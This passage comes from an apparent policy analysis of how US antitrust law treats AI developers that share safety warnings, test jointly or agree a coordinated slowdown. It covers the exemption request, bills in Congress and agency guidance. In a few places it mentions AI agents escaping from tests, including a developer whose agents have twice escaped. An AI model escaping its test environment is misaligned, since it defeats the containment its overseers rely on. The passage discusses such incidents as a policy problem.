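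Kanter's distinction between legitimate collaboration and a cartel is sound, but companies need to know where he would draw the line. He and Khan led the agencies in December 2024, when they withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. The agencies did so partly because the guidelines contained little about AI. Even so, Kanter and Khan are not in the best position to say that the law is clear enough after removing the main general explanation of it.

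### Congress and governments abroad

The first replies from Congress were hostile. Two Republican senators criticized the idea of an antitrust exemption on September 15, according to *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026), an investment blog post that is weak evidence for anything beyond the mood. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, citing The Hill, reported that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies worried that even a limited waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

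Banks and Schiff had already made more progress than this reaction suggests. Bloomberg's source said their bill had become part of the annual defense bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on September 17 that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. Her headline uses only "sought", which suggests that the exemption's place in the bill was no longer safe.

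The final text was still private in early December, but Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that negotiators could release it within days. The House version would also renew the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, which expires on December 11, so two of the main protections for warnings between rivals depended on the same negotiations.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version would expand incident reporting, add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, and override only state laws that are less strict. This would meet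 some of the requests in Amodei's November essay, but auditing how a company uses AI to build AI would not limit how fast it does so.

Neither the European Commission nor the British government seems to have replied publicly to the request, which is unsurprising because Amodei had addressed it to Washington. But an American waiver would not protect the same companies under European competition law.

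### The inquiry into collaboration guidelines

The Justice Department and the FTC had begun a more orderly process months before Amodei's essay, when they asked on February 23, 2026 for public comments on new guidance for collaborations among competitors. Three of the submissions show how far even supporters of such guidance would go.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute asked on May 21 for safe harbors covering AI safety and AI security. It argued that the 2014 cyber statement deals with items such as threat signatures and IP addresses, but does not adequately cover jailbreaks or poisoned training data. The institute also wanted protection for work on model drift (a model's behavior changing over time) and hallucinations (confident false answers).

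Including hallucinations would make the safe harbor far too wide. Nearly every developer competes on accuracy, so rivals could present much of their ordinary product research as safety work. Including jailbreaks is easier to justify, because a flaw that several models share threatens the users of all of them, and few customers choose a product for its resistance to jailbreaks.

Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel whose April submission the institute quotes, also favored safe harbors but would exclude, among other things, naked agreements on price or output, restraints unrelated to a venture's legitimate purpose, and exchanges of sensitive information that the venture doesn't need. Safe harbors on those terms would not cover a joint slowdown with no research project attached.

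ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, from a technology policy think tank, did not discuss AI safety. Its proposals still matter because they would set the general rules. ITIF wants the agencies to restore an old safe harbor for exchanging information, which applied under these conditions:

- A third party manages the collection.
- The information is more than three months old.
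- At least five companies contribute to each statistic, and none supplies more than 25 percent of it.
- Nobody can identify one company's data in the result.

An urgent warning fails nearly every condition because it is new, comes from one company and must be specific. Under the three-month rule, Hugging Face could not have shared traces of the July attack until mid-October. ITIF would go further than the old rule, but mainly for data that is anonymous, aggregated or old.

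ITIF's proposal on joint research is more useful. The withdrawn guidelines presumed a research venture lawful if at least three other independent efforts could do similar work. Suppose the market consists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. A venture between two of them would qualify because three rivals would remain, but a venture among three would not. ITIF suggests extending the presumption to any venture that would not create a monopoly or duopoly in research. The three-company venture would then qualify, because there would be three separate efforts. The presumption still would not cover a venture of all five, which would be the most useful kind for a safety problem that every developer shares.

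These submissions came before the attack on Hugging Face and barely address agents that escape from tests. By early December the agencies had apparently not published new guidelines or an updated cyber statement. No business review letter on AI safety seems to have appeared either, although in July the Justice Department had invited companies to apply for such letters.

The administration has been more eager to support cooperation that protects American companies from Chinese rivals than cooperation that might slow the American companies themselves. In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly Chinese, of copying American models through distillation on an industrial scale, and promised that the government would help companies coordinate against it. The Banks–Schiff bill covers the same subject.

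### Investigations of the same companies

A company that asks for antitrust clearance has to explain its plans to agencies that may also be investigating it. On September 30 an FTC official confirmed an industrywide investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported that the investigation had been under way for weeks, so the FTC was probably already investigating the companies when Ferguson spoke at Georgetown.

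The Justice Department formed a Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5 to coordinate its AI-related enforcement. Woodward leads it with Stephen Weiss, another senior official. Woodward is therefore both offering the labs a meeting about antitrust and directing a group that could bring cases against them. On December 3 the task force announced guidance for prosecutors on judging companies' compliance programs. According to STL.News' *DOJ AI compliance guidance places corporate oversight at the center* (2026), the guidance focuses mainly on limits on what automated systems may do, continuing monitoring, and independent testing. The guidance creates no new crime and does not cover agreements between competitors.

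Cooperation could increase or decrease as a result. A company that lets a rival or an outside evaluator test its models can cite that as independent testing if prosecutors examine its controls. But if a developer asks for a business review letter on a joint halt and explains that its own agents have twice escaped, the department's practice of not prosecuting what a company discloses in its request may not extend to a case about the escapes.

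Democrats in Congress also plan to investigate companies' disclosure of safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. This should make concealment riskier, but it gives lawyers another reason to review every message to a competitor before anyone sends it, which could delay urgent warnings.

### The dispute over motive

Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made the sharpest objection from within the industry. On September 13 he called Amodei's proposal the latest attempt by Silicon Valley's leading companies to shape regulation. Rules for such an important technology, he wrote, should not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez has an interest too, because Cohere competes with those companies. A slowdown that bound only the leaders would help Cohere catch up, but one that bound everyone would preserve their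 lead.

Hanley and Rao called the request a ruse, but their October article proposes a structure for safety talks that could operate until there is "real leadership" in Washington. They and Gomez object more to private companies deciding the terms than to the companies talking.

Some conservatives distrust the whole safety campaign. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was attacking the company's support for regulation, almost a year before the waiver request. Other conservatives disagree. Banks sponsored the narrow exemption, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute wants safe harbors because it hopes that voluntary cooperation will reduce the need for regulation.

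The critics can cite Amodei's own statement that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", since a cartel member could say the same about an agreement to limit production. But a company that sincerely feared its own models would also want coordinated pacing, because otherwise it would lose customers by being careful.

The request is therefore weak evidence of motive. Better evidence will be whether companies accept terms that limit their own control, such as an outside tester and a fixed end date, because a company that mainly wanted to protect its position would resist them.

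By that standard, Anthropic's record is fairly good. It accepted evaluators who can publish findings against its wishes, paused some of its own training, and now supports speed limits set by a government. Ferguson would still notice that the company wants more regulation. Anthropic could answer him best by not requesting an exemption in any proposal where the law sets the pace.

### What the antitrust experts preferred

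In November, the Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of experts whether a safety agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities needs special protection. They could answer that existing principles are enough, or that companies need an exemption or guidance. The most common answer was that guidance would help but an exemption would be a mistake.

The contributors gave varied reasons. One thought a standard-setting organization could handle safety within current law. Another wanted regulation before release because the major developers had already shown that their incentives did not protect the public. A third thought a business review letter suited the problem well but wished for more confidence in today's agencies. At least one would accept either an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, but feared a slippery slope without one of them.

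The strongest objection was that if agencies may excuse harm to competition because an agreement makes the world safer, other companies will ask them to do the same for jobs, the environment or whatever goal is popular at the time. The contributor who raised this preferred guidance to a statute, partly because they saw guidance as further removed from politics. That is debatable when the FTC's chairman says the president sets AI policy.

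The panel's preference is of limited use for a slowdown because the question combined slowing with coordinating, and a contributor who thought current law could handle "legitimate cooperation" did not say whether that included a halt.

### Prospects for warnings, joint testing and a slowdown

Of the 2026 requests, those to protect warnings have the best prospects. Ferguson's complaint about moats barely applies to a message that an agent has escaped, Woodward has offered to consider new guidance, and Kanter regards legitimate security cooperation as already lawful. The Banks–Schiff bill would extend protection to warnings about biological threats, which the 2015 law does not cover. If the final defense bill omits this extension, an updated policy statement is a plausible substitute, though it would not stop private suits. Some new protection for warnings in 2027 seems more likely than not.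 Even without it, the antitrust risk of a short technical warning is small, and so a poor reason to withhold one.

The legal position of joint testing is reasonable, but the agencies have done little to improve it. Companies can already use the 1993 research law, and they could request a business review letter on a specific testing plan. If they applied in early December with complete documents and the department met its old target of 60 to 90 days, they would have an answer by about early March. Companies may hold back because the department normally publishes the request and subscribers are already suing four of them over alleged coordination. But applying would be a small burden, and the reply would be much more informative than another speech.

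A joint slowdown has poor prospects as a private agreement. No senior official at either antitrust agency has publicly supported one, the Banks–Schiff bill does not cover it, and even Abbott's friendly proposal would exclude it unless it were part of a genuine joint project. Holland & Knight conclude that existing safe harbors give only partial protection, which makes government involvement and perhaps legislation important. The administration could try the voluntary agreements that the Defense Production Act allows, but no official seems to have proposed this for AI.

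The remaining option is a law that sets the pace directly, as Amodei proposed in November. The new Congress will be more interested in such a law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier model safety and sees some support for them in both parties. It also warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

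Democrats will have 56 senators, so most bills will need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. A reporting and audit law could plausibly attract enough Republicans, especially after another serious incident. A statutory limit on how fast companies may improve their models would be much harder to pass. If President Trump vetoed one, supporters would need 67 senators and, with every House member voting, 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Trahan's bill must start again in January, because bills that have not become law expire with the old Congress.
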